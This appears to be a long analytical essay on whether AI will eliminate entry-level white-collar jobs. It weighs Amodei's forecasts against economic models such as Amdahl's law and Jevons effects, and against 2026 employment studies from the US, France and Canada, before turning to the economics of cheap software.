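### Does "college student" overstate or understate AI now?

As of December 2026, Amodei's comparison greatly understates what AI knows and which problems it can solve. No college student could match GPT-6 Astra's score in research mathematics. But the comparison still overstates how far AI can be trusted to take on a day's work and finish it.

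Junior office work falls between the two, so the comparison only partly supports the jobs forecast. Much of this work consists of short, well-described assignments that senior staff check anyway. An agent could therefore reduce the number of graduates a firm needs without being as dependable as a graduate.

Suppose a manager has ten tasks that would each take a junior two hours, and an AI agent gets half of them right. If checking takes 15 minutes a task, the firm spends 2.5 hours checking and 10 hours having a junior redo the failures, for a total of 12.5 hours instead of 20. If checking takes an hour a task, the firm saves no time. Checking a summary against a two-page letter is quick, but checking a financial model may take nearly as long as building it.

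OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and the researchers work in one of AI's strongest fields and can readily tell whether code is any good. Still, their answer suggests that an employer might prefer agents to some of its staff long before agents can do everything those people do.

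## Does automating most of a job remove the job?

A junior employee wouldn't necessarily lose her job if AI could do 90 percent of it. On stage with Dimon on 5 May 2026, Amodei argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". Lichtenberg reported that Amodei thinks the 10 percent expands to fill people's working day and makes them about ten times as productive.

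The two economists Amodei credited differ on whether AI will increase employment. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, predicts that it will increase both productivity and employment. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago thinks employment could go either way, depending largely on how much more people buy when prices fall. According to a summary of a podcast interview with him, *Alex Imas on Why Economists Might Be Getting AI Wrong* (2026), he warned that AI may advance too fast for the economy to create replacement jobs.

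Amodei had made this argument himself in his January essay, where he used the same figures, 90 percent and tenfold, to describe one stage in the history of farming. Better ploughs first made farmers more productive. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks, and farmers did more of what was left, which is the stage he focused on in May. Eventually combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, and farm employment collapsed.

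### Amdahl's law and the tenfold limit

Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The denominator is the new time as a share of the old. The untouched part, 1 − f, takes as long as before, and the rest takes 1/s as long.

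A lawyer spends nine hours of a ten-hour case reviewing documents and one hour advising the client, so f = 0.9. If AI makes the review ten times faster, the case takes 1.9 hours and she is 5.3 times as productive. Even if the review takes no time, the case still takes an hour, so she can be at most ten times as productive.

Amodei's tenfold gain is therefore the maximum. If the lawyer spends two hours checking the AI's review, the case takes three hours and her productivity rises 3.3 times. The 90 percent also has to be a share of her time. If AI does nine of her ten tasks but the tenth takes half her day, f is 0.5 and her productivity can at most double.

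People can also use the time they save to do the remaining work better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, published by Imas and Shukla in March 2026, explains a model of this by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Gans and Goldfarb call it an "O-ring" model, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one badly done task can ruin the whole product. In the model, the value of the output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it.

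Suppose a job has ten tasks and the worker's output is the product of the quality of each. If she does every task at a quality of 1, her output is 1. AI then takes over nine of the tasks at quality θ, and she spends all her time on the tenth, raising its quality to 10, so her output becomes 10 × θ^9. If the AI is as good as she was, output rises tenfold. Even if the AI is only 78 percent as good, output rises slightly, because she does the last task ten times as well.

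The argument's weak point is its assumption that ten times the hours give ten times the quality. A lawyer who spends ten hours on a client's strategy instead of one probably doesn't give advice ten times as good. Most of the gain would have to come from finding and serving more clients.

### When cheaper work means more jobs

The optimistic answer is that lower prices bring in the clients. The 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. According to Fortune (2026), he called it "a confusion of ideas" to expect consumption to fall. Each task took less coal, but cheaper steam power made many more uses worthwhile. Economists call this the *Jevons paradox*.

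In a note for Apollo of 28 April 2026, Slok extends the idea from coal to labour. He describes a "Jevons employment effect", in which professional work gets cheaper and clients buy so much more of it that the number of firms and workers grows.

Whether that happens depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose each worker becomes A times as productive and the price falls in proportion, to 1/A of what it was. If the elasticity is e at every price, customers buy A^e times as much. Each unit now takes 1/A as much labour, so the labour needed changes by:

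A^e × 1/A = A^(e − 1)

The table applies this to Amodei's tenfold gain, starting with 100 workers.

| Elasticity (e) | Amount customers buy | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 316 |

Imas and Shukla give an example of the first row. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, then learn to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm dismisses nine workers. Amodei's claim that "everyone" does the remaining 10 percent holds only if the elasticity of demand is at least 1, which here means customers buy at least ten times as many calculators.

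The formula overstates how many workers firms would keep, because it assumes that the price falls as far as productivity rises, and wages are only part of a firm's costs. If a piece of legal work costs $100, half of it for wages and half for rent, insurance and other expenses, a tenfold rise in productivity cuts the wage cost to $5, but the work still costs $55. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients would buy about 2.5 times as much, and the firm would need only a quarter of its lawyers. To keep them all, it would need an elasticity of nearly 4. Firms that keep some of the savings as profit would need even fewer lawyers.

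On the other hand, the formula leaves out rising incomes. If AI makes clients richer, they may buy more legal advice at any price.

### Nobody has measured the elasticities that matter

For legal, accounting and software work, no one seems to know whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Imas has asked for a "Manhattan Project" to collect such figures across the economy, according to *The one piece of data that could actually shed light on your*, a summary of an article about his proposal. Without these figures, economists can't forecast whether higher productivity in a given job will lead to hiring or layoffs.

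Slok's note doesn't supply the missing evidence. Its chart of expanding professional markets is labeled "Illustration" and contains no data. His other two charts show falling unemployment among young workers and record numbers of new businesses. He thinks AI is the likely reason, but both could have happened without it. Apollo also has a financial interest in AI adoption. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Apollo among the investors in a $1.5 billion venture to bring Claude into mid-sized companies.

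In June, Slok (2026) offered another example in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*. Total spending on language models has roughly doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token, the unit of text for which AI companies charge, has fallen more than 90 percent since 2023. This is good evidence that demand for AI is elastic, but we can infer little from it about demand for accountants, and some of the extra spending may pay for agents that do accountants' work.

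arachnemag, in *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, quotes the writer David Oks, who suspects that demand for most things people produce is much more elastic than we realise. It probably varies a good deal from one service to another. A household files one tax return a year however little it costs, while a business that could never afford its own software might order some if the price fell far enough. Legal work probably includes both kinds. A company won't want ten times as many annual filings, but it might ask for advice on contracts it now signs unread.

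So the Jevons argument is probably stronger for software than for routine accounting, but nobody can yet put a number on either.

### AI may take over the last 10 percent too

The lawyer in the example keeps her job because AI can't advise the client. Amodei expects such limits to disappear as developers train new models on what the old ones got wrong.

As more of a job is automated, demand also has to grow more to keep everyone employed. At 90 percent automation, customers have to buy up to ten times as much. At 99 percent, the limit in Amdahl's law rises from 10 to 100, so they have to buy up to a hundred times as much, which few services could sell at any price.

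Employers also have more reason to automate the last task than the first. Imas and Shukla imagine a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm still needs the worker if her job has 19 other tasks, but it can stop paying her if this is the only task left. With 100 such workers on $100,000 a year each, the firm would recover its investment in a year.

They conclude that jobs built around a few tasks are most at risk, and they worry more about truck drivers than about management consultants. Driving is most of a trucker's job, while a consultant researches, analyses data, prepares presentations, talks to clients and coordinates a team. But the consultant they describe sounds experienced. A new recruit who spends most of the week on slides and spreadsheets may have a job nearly as narrow as the driver's.

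*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, an American study of data from 2010 to 2023, supports part of this. Firms' demand for an occupation fell when AI could do more of its tasks on average. When the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could shift their effort to the others, which offset some of the loss. The overall effect on employment was modest. A job that is 90 percent automated leaves workers few other tasks to shift to, so it is closer to the case in which demand fell. However, most of the data predate systems like Claude.

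Gans responds directly to Amodei's remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. He agrees that the remaining tasks can become more valuable, especially when the quality of the whole service depends on them, but adds that firms can redraw jobs after automating part of them. If AI starts reading a hospital's scans, the hospital might ask its radiologists both to consult with doctors and to monitor the AI, or it might give those duties to different specialists. Amodei pictures each employee keeping her own 10 percent, but an employer could just as well combine what remains of ten jobs into one.

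### The remaining work may be senior work

Even if demand grows enough to employ more people, those hired may not be the people who lost their work. Gans uses research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson to explain why. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk still has to handle exceptions, solve problems and deal with clients. Fewer people can do that, so wages may rise while employment falls. If technology instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people qualify for it, so employment may rise while wages fall.

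Amodei's examples of junior work are mostly of the first kind. As Lichtenberg points out, growing demand for legal services would benefit the partners of large law firms, but it wouldn't bring back the document review that first-year associates used to do. Imagine a partner who advises clients with the help of nine associates. If AI does the associates' work and the number of clients grows tenfold, the firm needs ten partners and no associates, so it employs as many people as before but has no entry-level jobs.

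The Jevons paradox might refute a prediction of mass unemployment among lawyers, but Amodei's forecast is about entry-level jobs. Junior lawyers could still lose theirs unless firms also find work for beginners.

JPMorgan's staffing shows a milder version of this shift. 陳's *Anthropic 執行長與摩根大通掌門人深入對談*, a Chinese-language report on the May discussion, says the bank's operations and back-office jobs declined over the previous year while client-facing jobs that bring in revenue grew by 4 percent. The bank has a large programme for moving affected employees into new posts, which helps existing staff more than graduates who have not yet been hired.

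*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to Oks, accepts that tasks AI can't do may keep people in work, but argues that the labour market could still become worse for them.

### Cash machines and the time demand needs to grow

Bank tellers are the usual historical test of these ideas. Cash machines took over one of their main tasks, handing out money, but the total number of tellers in the United States held up for decades. Gans cites two 2015 articles on what happened, by Autor and by the economist James Bessen. With machines, a branch needed fewer tellers and cost less to run, so banks opened more branches. The remaining tellers spent more time advising customers and selling them other services.

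The same arithmetic applies as for the lawyers, on a smaller scale. If a branch goes from 15 tellers to 10, banks need 50% more branches to employ the same number of tellers. Banks opened more branches partly because branches became cheaper and partly because American lawmakers relaxed the rules on where banks could operate. Crediting the whole expansion to cash machines therefore overstates how well the Jevons effect protects jobs.

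Lichtenberg tells the story as a warning, saying that teller employment fell sharply over two decades as activity moved away from the branch. Each version is accurate for a different period. Teller jobs survived the cash machine, which automated a task, but declined when online banking left customers with less need of a branch and removed much of the reason for the job.

Either way, tellers and banks had a long time to adjust. Suppose office workers become ten times as productive and prices fall to match. To keep them all employed, demand would have to grow by 8 percent a year if this takes 30 years, or by 58 percent a year if it takes five. Customers need time to notice that a service has become cheaper and think of new uses for it. Some uses of electricity beyond lighting, for example, took decades to appear.

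Amodei acknowledged this problem on 5 May when he warned about the speed of AI. His original forecast runs only to 2030, so demand that expands in the 2040s would come too late to prevent the job losses he predicted.

### Dimon's optimism and the choice firms have

On 5 May, Dimon made a broader argument than the Jevons paradox. He cited agriculture, electricity and the internet, and said capitalist societies are "very good at recreating jobs". On this view, an occupation can shrink without lasting harm to employment because people find work elsewhere. He conceded that a town that loses its factory may not be better off.

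Jamie Dimon is known as more optimistic than Amodei, but he is also less certain than that reputation suggests. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying "we don't really know how quickly it's going to go". When an interviewer at Davos in January asked him about losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, he replied that he didn't know about that. He said AI would eliminate some jobs, change others and "probably" add some, and that it might go too fast for society (World Economic Forum, 2026). In CBS News' *Jamie Dimon says "life will be better" with AI, but notes risks*, he also named speed as the risk but expected more jobs in the long run. *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs* (Revell, 2026) reports that by July he was telling people to stop being "breathless" about job losses.

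The two men therefore disagree mainly about what happens after the next few years. Dimon expects the economy to create new jobs for people, as it has before. Amodei doubts it, because he thinks AI will be able to do the new jobs too.

Amodei told the audience that "companies have a choice" between doing the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with the resources they have, which takes creativity. He had made the same distinction in January, between "cost savings" and "innovation". He thought AI companies could steer customers towards innovation to some extent, but that the market would inevitably produce both.

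One firm can choose growth more easily than a whole industry can. If an accounting firm becomes ten times as productive, it can keep its staff by winning clients from its rivals. If every firm becomes that productive and the public wants only three times as much accounting, the industry will need fewer than a third of its accountants. Firms can avoid those job losses only by inventing services that people didn't buy before, which is presumably why Amodei mentioned creativity.

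### From May's reassurance to June's warning

On 5 May, when the discussion turned to a Wall Street Journal report that AI could cause unemployment of 20 to 30 percent, Amodei said "I don't think anyone knows". He didn't say that the danger had passed, and he wanted governments to prepare for the pessimistic case now because policy takes two or three years to catch up. He also complained that people on Twitter share only the most "salacious" part of what he says.

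Five weeks later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei put the pessimistic case first. He wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be inherent in a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. In May he had used the Jevons paradox to explain how jobs might survive, but he now wrote in a footnote that the pace of AI might overwhelm both that effect and comparative advantage.

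Amodei kept some of the optimism he had expressed in May. He expected AI to create new economic opportunities, including billion-dollar companies run by one person. He said Anthropic tries to help customers do more with the staff they have, and he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom".

Lichtenberg suggests that either new evidence or political and commercial pressure could explain Amodei's softer tone in May. His view changed less than his tone. In January he said he would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the usual pattern of recovery, so his "decent possibility" in June is, if anything, more cautious. The May and June remarks are also compatible, because people may do ten times as much of the last 10 percent of the job for a few years, until AI can do that too.

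## What employment data show so far

American employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, but have mostly kept their experienced workers in those jobs. The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The piece summarises a new version of their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), first released in August 2025.

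### What the 19 percent means

ADP runs the payroll for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks, divided the ranking into fifths, and measured how employment in each fifth had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

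Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 1,000 young people who worked in the exposed occupations in 2022, about 890 do now. There would be 1,100 if employment in those occupations had grown like the rest, so the shortfall is 19 percent. About half of it is lost jobs, and the other half is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

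Older workers did much better, with employment of people aged 35 to 49 rising by about 10 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample, so the economists see no widespread job losses.

Employment among young workers weakened because firms hired fewer of them. The share of young workers who quit or were dismissed fell after 2022, at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Pay doesn't seem to have adjusted much, although the records cover only base salary, not bonuses or stock.

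Using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, the economists also found that youth employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks. They found no such pattern in occupations where people use it mainly to augment their own work. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason for a general slowdown to hit those occupations hardest.

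The gap has grown more slowly than the headlines suggest. The first version of the paper reported a 13 percent decline and the November 2025 version reported 16 percent, but both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19 percent figure comes from a simple comparison without that adjustment. The same comparison showed a 15 percent gap in July 2025.

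### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Fortune reported that critics of the first version, including economists at Google, objected that something other than AI could have caused the gap. Interest rates were an obvious candidate, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing is expensive.

To test whether interest rates caused the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations whose employment is estimated to respond similarly to rates. If rates were the cause, the gap should have shrunk, but it barely changed. Youth employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth without the adjustment, and by 17.8 points with it. Occupations that are sensitive to rates are not always exposed to AI, which can do little construction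 work, for example. The test is limited because the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods. Still, the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall, which is harder to explain if rates caused it.

A more serious alternative explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back. To test this, the economists repeated the analysis without computer occupations, and the result was essentially unchanged. They then repeated it without technology firms, and the result was slightly smaller.

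Firms outside technology could have over-hired too, since exposed occupations did well in the pandemic. By mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018–19. Their relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Reversing the boom accounts for 13 of those points, leaving about 17 that over-hiring doesn't explain. The boom was also already over by November 2022, so a simple correction should have stopped then.

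The case that AI caused the gap is weakest when education is taken into account. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap falls from 18 points to 9. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, and they can't rule out zero. Perhaps the pandemic left a generation of graduates less well prepared, which made employers less willing to hire them. But AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because they include few graduate jobs with low exposure to AI for comparison. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates.

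Economists also disagree about how much of the apparent AI effect on junior hiring is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data and still found a link between AI and junior hiring.

It is also unclear how well ADP's clients represent the country. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In a national census survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the ADP data for the same years, it was 13 points. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mostly for education, health and public administration.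 The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to young workers in general but probably a better one to the office jobs Amodei has in mind.

### Anthropic's economists and unemployment

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic researchers Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) looked for AI's effect on jobs in unemployment figures. They introduced a score called *observed exposure*. A job scores higher if AI could in theory do its tasks, if people use Claude for those tasks at work, and if a large share of that use is automation.

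Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers with high exposure scores. Their result for young people was closer to Stanford's. They found a 14 percent relative decline in hiring into exposed occupations, which they describe as barely statistically significant. Young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or changed careers, and surveys don't record job changes very accurately.

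McCrory returned to the subject in July 2026 in an essay on X, which The Free Press adapted. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. There were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, and newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, at least not because of AI. According to a digest of the essay by Peregian Digital Hub, he noted that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened over the past year, but found this hard to separate from the effects of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter money and remote work.

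Lichtenberg argues that if AI were replacing junior consultants, lawyers and analysts as fast as Amodei described, McCrory's comparison should already show it. It would if firms were dismissing juniors, but this is much less clear if firms have stopped recruiting them, because the US household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation in the survey, so her unemployment doesn't raise the rate for analysts or lawyers. Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026) notes that exposed workers are also more likely to be older, better educated and well paid, so their average unemployment rate is a poor guide to how beginners are doing.

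The same problem limits a study by the Budget Lab at Yale. Its researchers, writing for Brookings, found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed, and that the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs was not rising.

Figures for recent graduates don't depend on a previous occupation, and they look worse. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks this group, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, puts recent graduates' unemployment rate at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. The rate for all workers rose by about 0.7 points, from roughly 3.5 percent in early 2023 to 4.2 percent in June 2026. Unemployment has clearly risen more among graduates, but their rate combines nurses with programmers, so it can't show how much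 of the difference is due to AI.

### France: less hiring, but also fewer departures

On 8 October 2026, the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris published a study of more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that this gap is 20.8 points for young workers and 3.8 points for workers over 50. Employers don't seem to have switched to temporary contracts, since hires on all types of contract fell by 22.1 percent in exposed occupations and rose slightly in the least exposed. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires in a year.

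The 28 percent fall in hiring reduced the number of young people employed by much less than 28 percent, because fewer of them left as well. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that endings of permanent contracts fell by 23 percent in exposed occupations. Suppose a company has 1,000 young employees and used to hire 300 and lose 300 every year. After changes of that size, it would hire about 215 and lose about 230, ending the year with about 985 young employees despite hiring about 85 fewer. Some of the fall in hiring may itself result from fewer people leaving, since firms then have fewer posts to fill.

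Unlike the Stanford team, the French researchers also had a survey of which companies use AI. Of about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 reported using it intensively. Compared with other firms, these had seen a worse trend in youth hiring since late 2022 but no significant fall in total employment. The survey asked about AI use only in early 2026, long after the differences in hiring had appeared, so firms that were already cutting back on juniors may have been quicker to adopt AI.

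An Irish government report found that firms had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring, according to Gizmodo. Danish researchers, by contrast, found that AI had reorganised tasks with no detectable average change in earnings or hours, according to Alliancy.

### Canada: one survey and two answers

Statistics Canada economists found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or caused more people to lose or leave their jobs. Their study, published in late October 2026, used data from the country's labour force survey from 2006 to August 2026.

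*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews, 2026) describes a study that compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could most easily substitute for people. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the second group. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed instead to American tariffs, rapid population growth and the aftermath of the pandemic.

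The age range may hide some of what is happening to graduates. A group that starts at 15 includes many teenagers who work in shops and restaurants, and fewer of those jobs would lower the rate for less exposed work. Canada also admitted a great many young people between 2022 and 2024. Nicolas Vincent, a deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, argued in a speech that this intensified competition for low-skilled and entry-level jobs, according to Western Standard's *Bank of Canada links immigration surge to rising youth unemployment crisis*. Hiring in less exposed jobs could therefore have been weak for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make exposed jobs look better by comparison.

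Staff at the Bank of Canada used the same survey and found a different result. In 2015–19, unemployed people from fully exposed occupations were 2.2 percentage points less likely to find a job than those from unexposed ones. By 2025 the difference was 13.9 points. Both figures are extrapolations, because no occupation is at either extreme, and gaps between actual jobs are smaller. The rate at which people lost or left jobs remained about the same in both kinds of work.

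The two Canadian analyses differ in several ways, each of which could affect the results. The Bank of Canada's staff used a different exposure score, covered all ages together, and started from 2015–19 rather than 2022. Their longer period includes the pandemic and at least three years before ChatGPT existed, so they may be attributing to AI a decline that began earlier. They present the results only as early signals.

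### How all these results can be true

| Study | Outcome | How it scores exposure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of full-time jobs | Tasks a language model could do, and actual use of Claude | Few small firms |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Unemployment | Work tasks people use Claude for, especially to automate them | Graduates who have never had a job |
| Banque de France and HEC | New permanent contracts | A language model's rating of the skills each job needs | What people did when they weren't hired |
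| Statistics Canada | Rates of hiring and leaving | Tasks AI can do, and whether it helps or replaces the worker | Teenagers and graduates in one group |
| Bank of Canada | Chance of finding work when unemployed | Tasks AI can do, allowing for ethics and regulation | No separate results for the young |

Slower hiring can do a lot of harm to young people while hardly affecting the national unemployment rate. The United States has about 9 million white-collar workers under 25. If the number of such jobs fell by 11 percent, as in the exposed part of the ADP sample, and everyone who missed out was looking for work, unemployment would rise by about a million people, or 0.6 percent of the labour force. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily hide a change of that size.

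The real increase would be smaller, because many of these people find other jobs, stay at university or stop looking for work, and so don't count as unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2 percent lower than in 2022. Vincent warned that long spells without work may lead some young Canadians to give up on joining the labour market.

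Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. A language model can do much of what a judge does, but judges score low on the index Bank of Canada staff used because people would consider it unethical to leave rulings to a machine. On the main measure Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, exposure is relatively low for lawyers and high for receptionists and bookkeeping clerks. First-year associates, Amodei's favourite example, may be much more exposed than the average lawyer, but a score for the whole occupation doesn't distinguish them from partners. So the Stanford result is strong evidence about young office workers in general but weaker evidence about some of the careers Amodei talks about most.

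### Telling AI from an ordinary slowdown

Weak hiring of young people does not by itself show that AI is responsible. In any slowdown, people with jobs can keep them, while those leaving school or university need to be hired. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) gives the example of teenagers' summer jobs, where seasonal hiring slowed sharply even in industries that AI barely affects.

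A better test would follow the same companies before and after they adopt AI. If junior hiring falls only after adoption, and more than at similar companies that didn't adopt, AI becomes a much more likely cause. The French survey would allow this if the Banque de France repeated it every year. The Stanford team can't do it with their current data because ADP removes its clients' names, so they compared US states instead. Youth employment in the most exposed jobs fell fastest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. One would expect this if AI were the cause, but those states probably also have many technology firms that over-hired.

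Even with good data on adoption, AI's effect on hiring would be hard to isolate, because companies don't adopt AI at random. The French researchers point out that firms with more remote work had already put their procedures into digital documents and later adopted AI faster. If such a firm hires fewer juniors, the cause could be remote work, AI, or both.

Data on output would help distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a slump. A law firm that has replaced associates with AI should handle as many cases as before with fewer people, whereas a firm in a slump has fewer cases. Economists would need data on hiring, AI use and sales for the same firm, but so far they mostly have national averages. US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 2 percent a year from early 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.6 percent before the pandemic, according to Peregian Digital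 Hub's digest of McCrory's essay. It grew faster in industries that use more AI. This gives some support to the view that AI is already making a difference, but productivity figures don't track who lost or gained a job.

Economists could also follow each graduating class for several years, recording whether its members are working, studying or doing neither, and the occupations of those who work. This would show where the missing juniors went, which none of the studies above can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent records for every worker in the country, with age and occupation. Those would at least settle whether young people who can't get jobs at ADP's client firms, which are mostly large, are finding similar work at small ones.

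The next upswing in hiring will help distinguish the effect of AI from that of the hiring slowdown, even without new data sources. If junior office jobs recover along with the rest, the slowdown was probably to blame. If they stay scarce while hiring picks up for experienced workers and for young people in jobs less exposed to AI, it will be much harder to dismiss AI as a cause.

### Eighteen months into a five-year forecast

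US unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, 18 months after Amodei told Axios it could reach 10 to 20 percent. The data show no sign of a rise toward that range. However, most of the period his forecast covers is still ahead, and a rise of that size could come quickly in a recession.

The other part of the forecast, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, has more support. Employers in the United States and France have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI without dismissing more of them, which is how Axios expected the process to begin. The effect is still much smaller than Amodei forecast. The Stanford gap widened from 15 to 19 percent in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would be about 36 percent in mid-2030, and it would have to widen nearly twice as fast to reach 50 percent by then.

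Even this comparison favors Amodei, because most of the gap had opened before he made the forecast. Since July 2025, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen only about 5 percent further behind, and AI may account for only part of that.

The payroll data may not yet show AI's full effect, because they end in June 2026, before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, and companies usually take a while to reorganise around new tools. Genre and Parpais surveyed French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI. The firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, far milder than losing half of their junior staff.

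McCrory's prediction can be checked first, in July 2027. He and Amodei could both be right, since unemployment might stay low until then and rise afterwards. But if the rate is still near 4 percent at that point, it will have to rise by at least 6 points in the following three years for Amodei's scenario to come true.

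## The prediction that software will cost almost nothing

In the Davos interview of January 2026, Amodei said software would become cheap, "maybe essentially free". According to the transcript in Chiang's *Read With Me*, he added that developers might no longer need to "amortize" a program (spread the cost of building it) across millions of users. He suggested that AI could make an app for a few cents just so the people at that meeting could talk to each other. In the same answer, he warned that "whole careers" built up over decades may disappear, though he thought society could adjust.

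The warning follows from the prediction because most of the cost of building software is programmers' pay. AI has also advanced further in programming than in any other office work, so if Amodei is right about jobs in general, the effects should appear early in programming.

### Why a program needs so many users

A program costs a lot to build and very little to copy. The company earns back the building cost from what each user pays beyond the cost of serving that user:

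users needed = building cost / (price − running cost per user)

If a subscription costs $60 a year, and hosting and support cost $10 per user, each user contributes $50 a year toward the cost of building the program. A program that cost $2 million to build needs 40,000 users to pay for itself within a year, while one that cost $200 needs four. No company would spend $2 million on a program that only one dental practice wants, but the practice could have its own for $200.

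The running cost matters just as much. If the program calls an AI model with each use and this raises the running cost to $55 per user, the $200 program needs 40 users to break even and the $2 million program needs 400,000. At $60 or more per user, neither program ever recovers the cost of building it.

The $200 also covers only the writing of the code. *The Customer Is the Builder*, by University of Utah researchers Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), lists the other costs for a customer that builds its own software: checking it, moving data into it, hosting it, maintaining it, and the damage if it fails. Suppose checking the $200 program takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, and maintaining it costs $100 a month. The first-year bill is then $3,400, and the program needs 68 users to break even. It would still need 64 if AI had written the code for free.

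### Cowork, Amodei's example

Amodei gave two pieces of evidence at Davos. Some engineering leads at Anthropic had told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what Claude produced. Anthropic had also just released Cowork, a tool for people who don't program. He said his staff had built it in a week and a half, "almost entirely" with the model Claude Opus. A Cowork user gives Claude access to a folder, and Claude can then sort the files, turn screenshots into a list of expenses, or draft a report from scattered notes.

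His staff gave much the same account. Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as saying that it built "all" of Cowork. Felix Rieseberg, who worked on Cowork, confirmed that building it took a week and a half. He said the team spent more time on product and architecture decisions than on individual lines of code.

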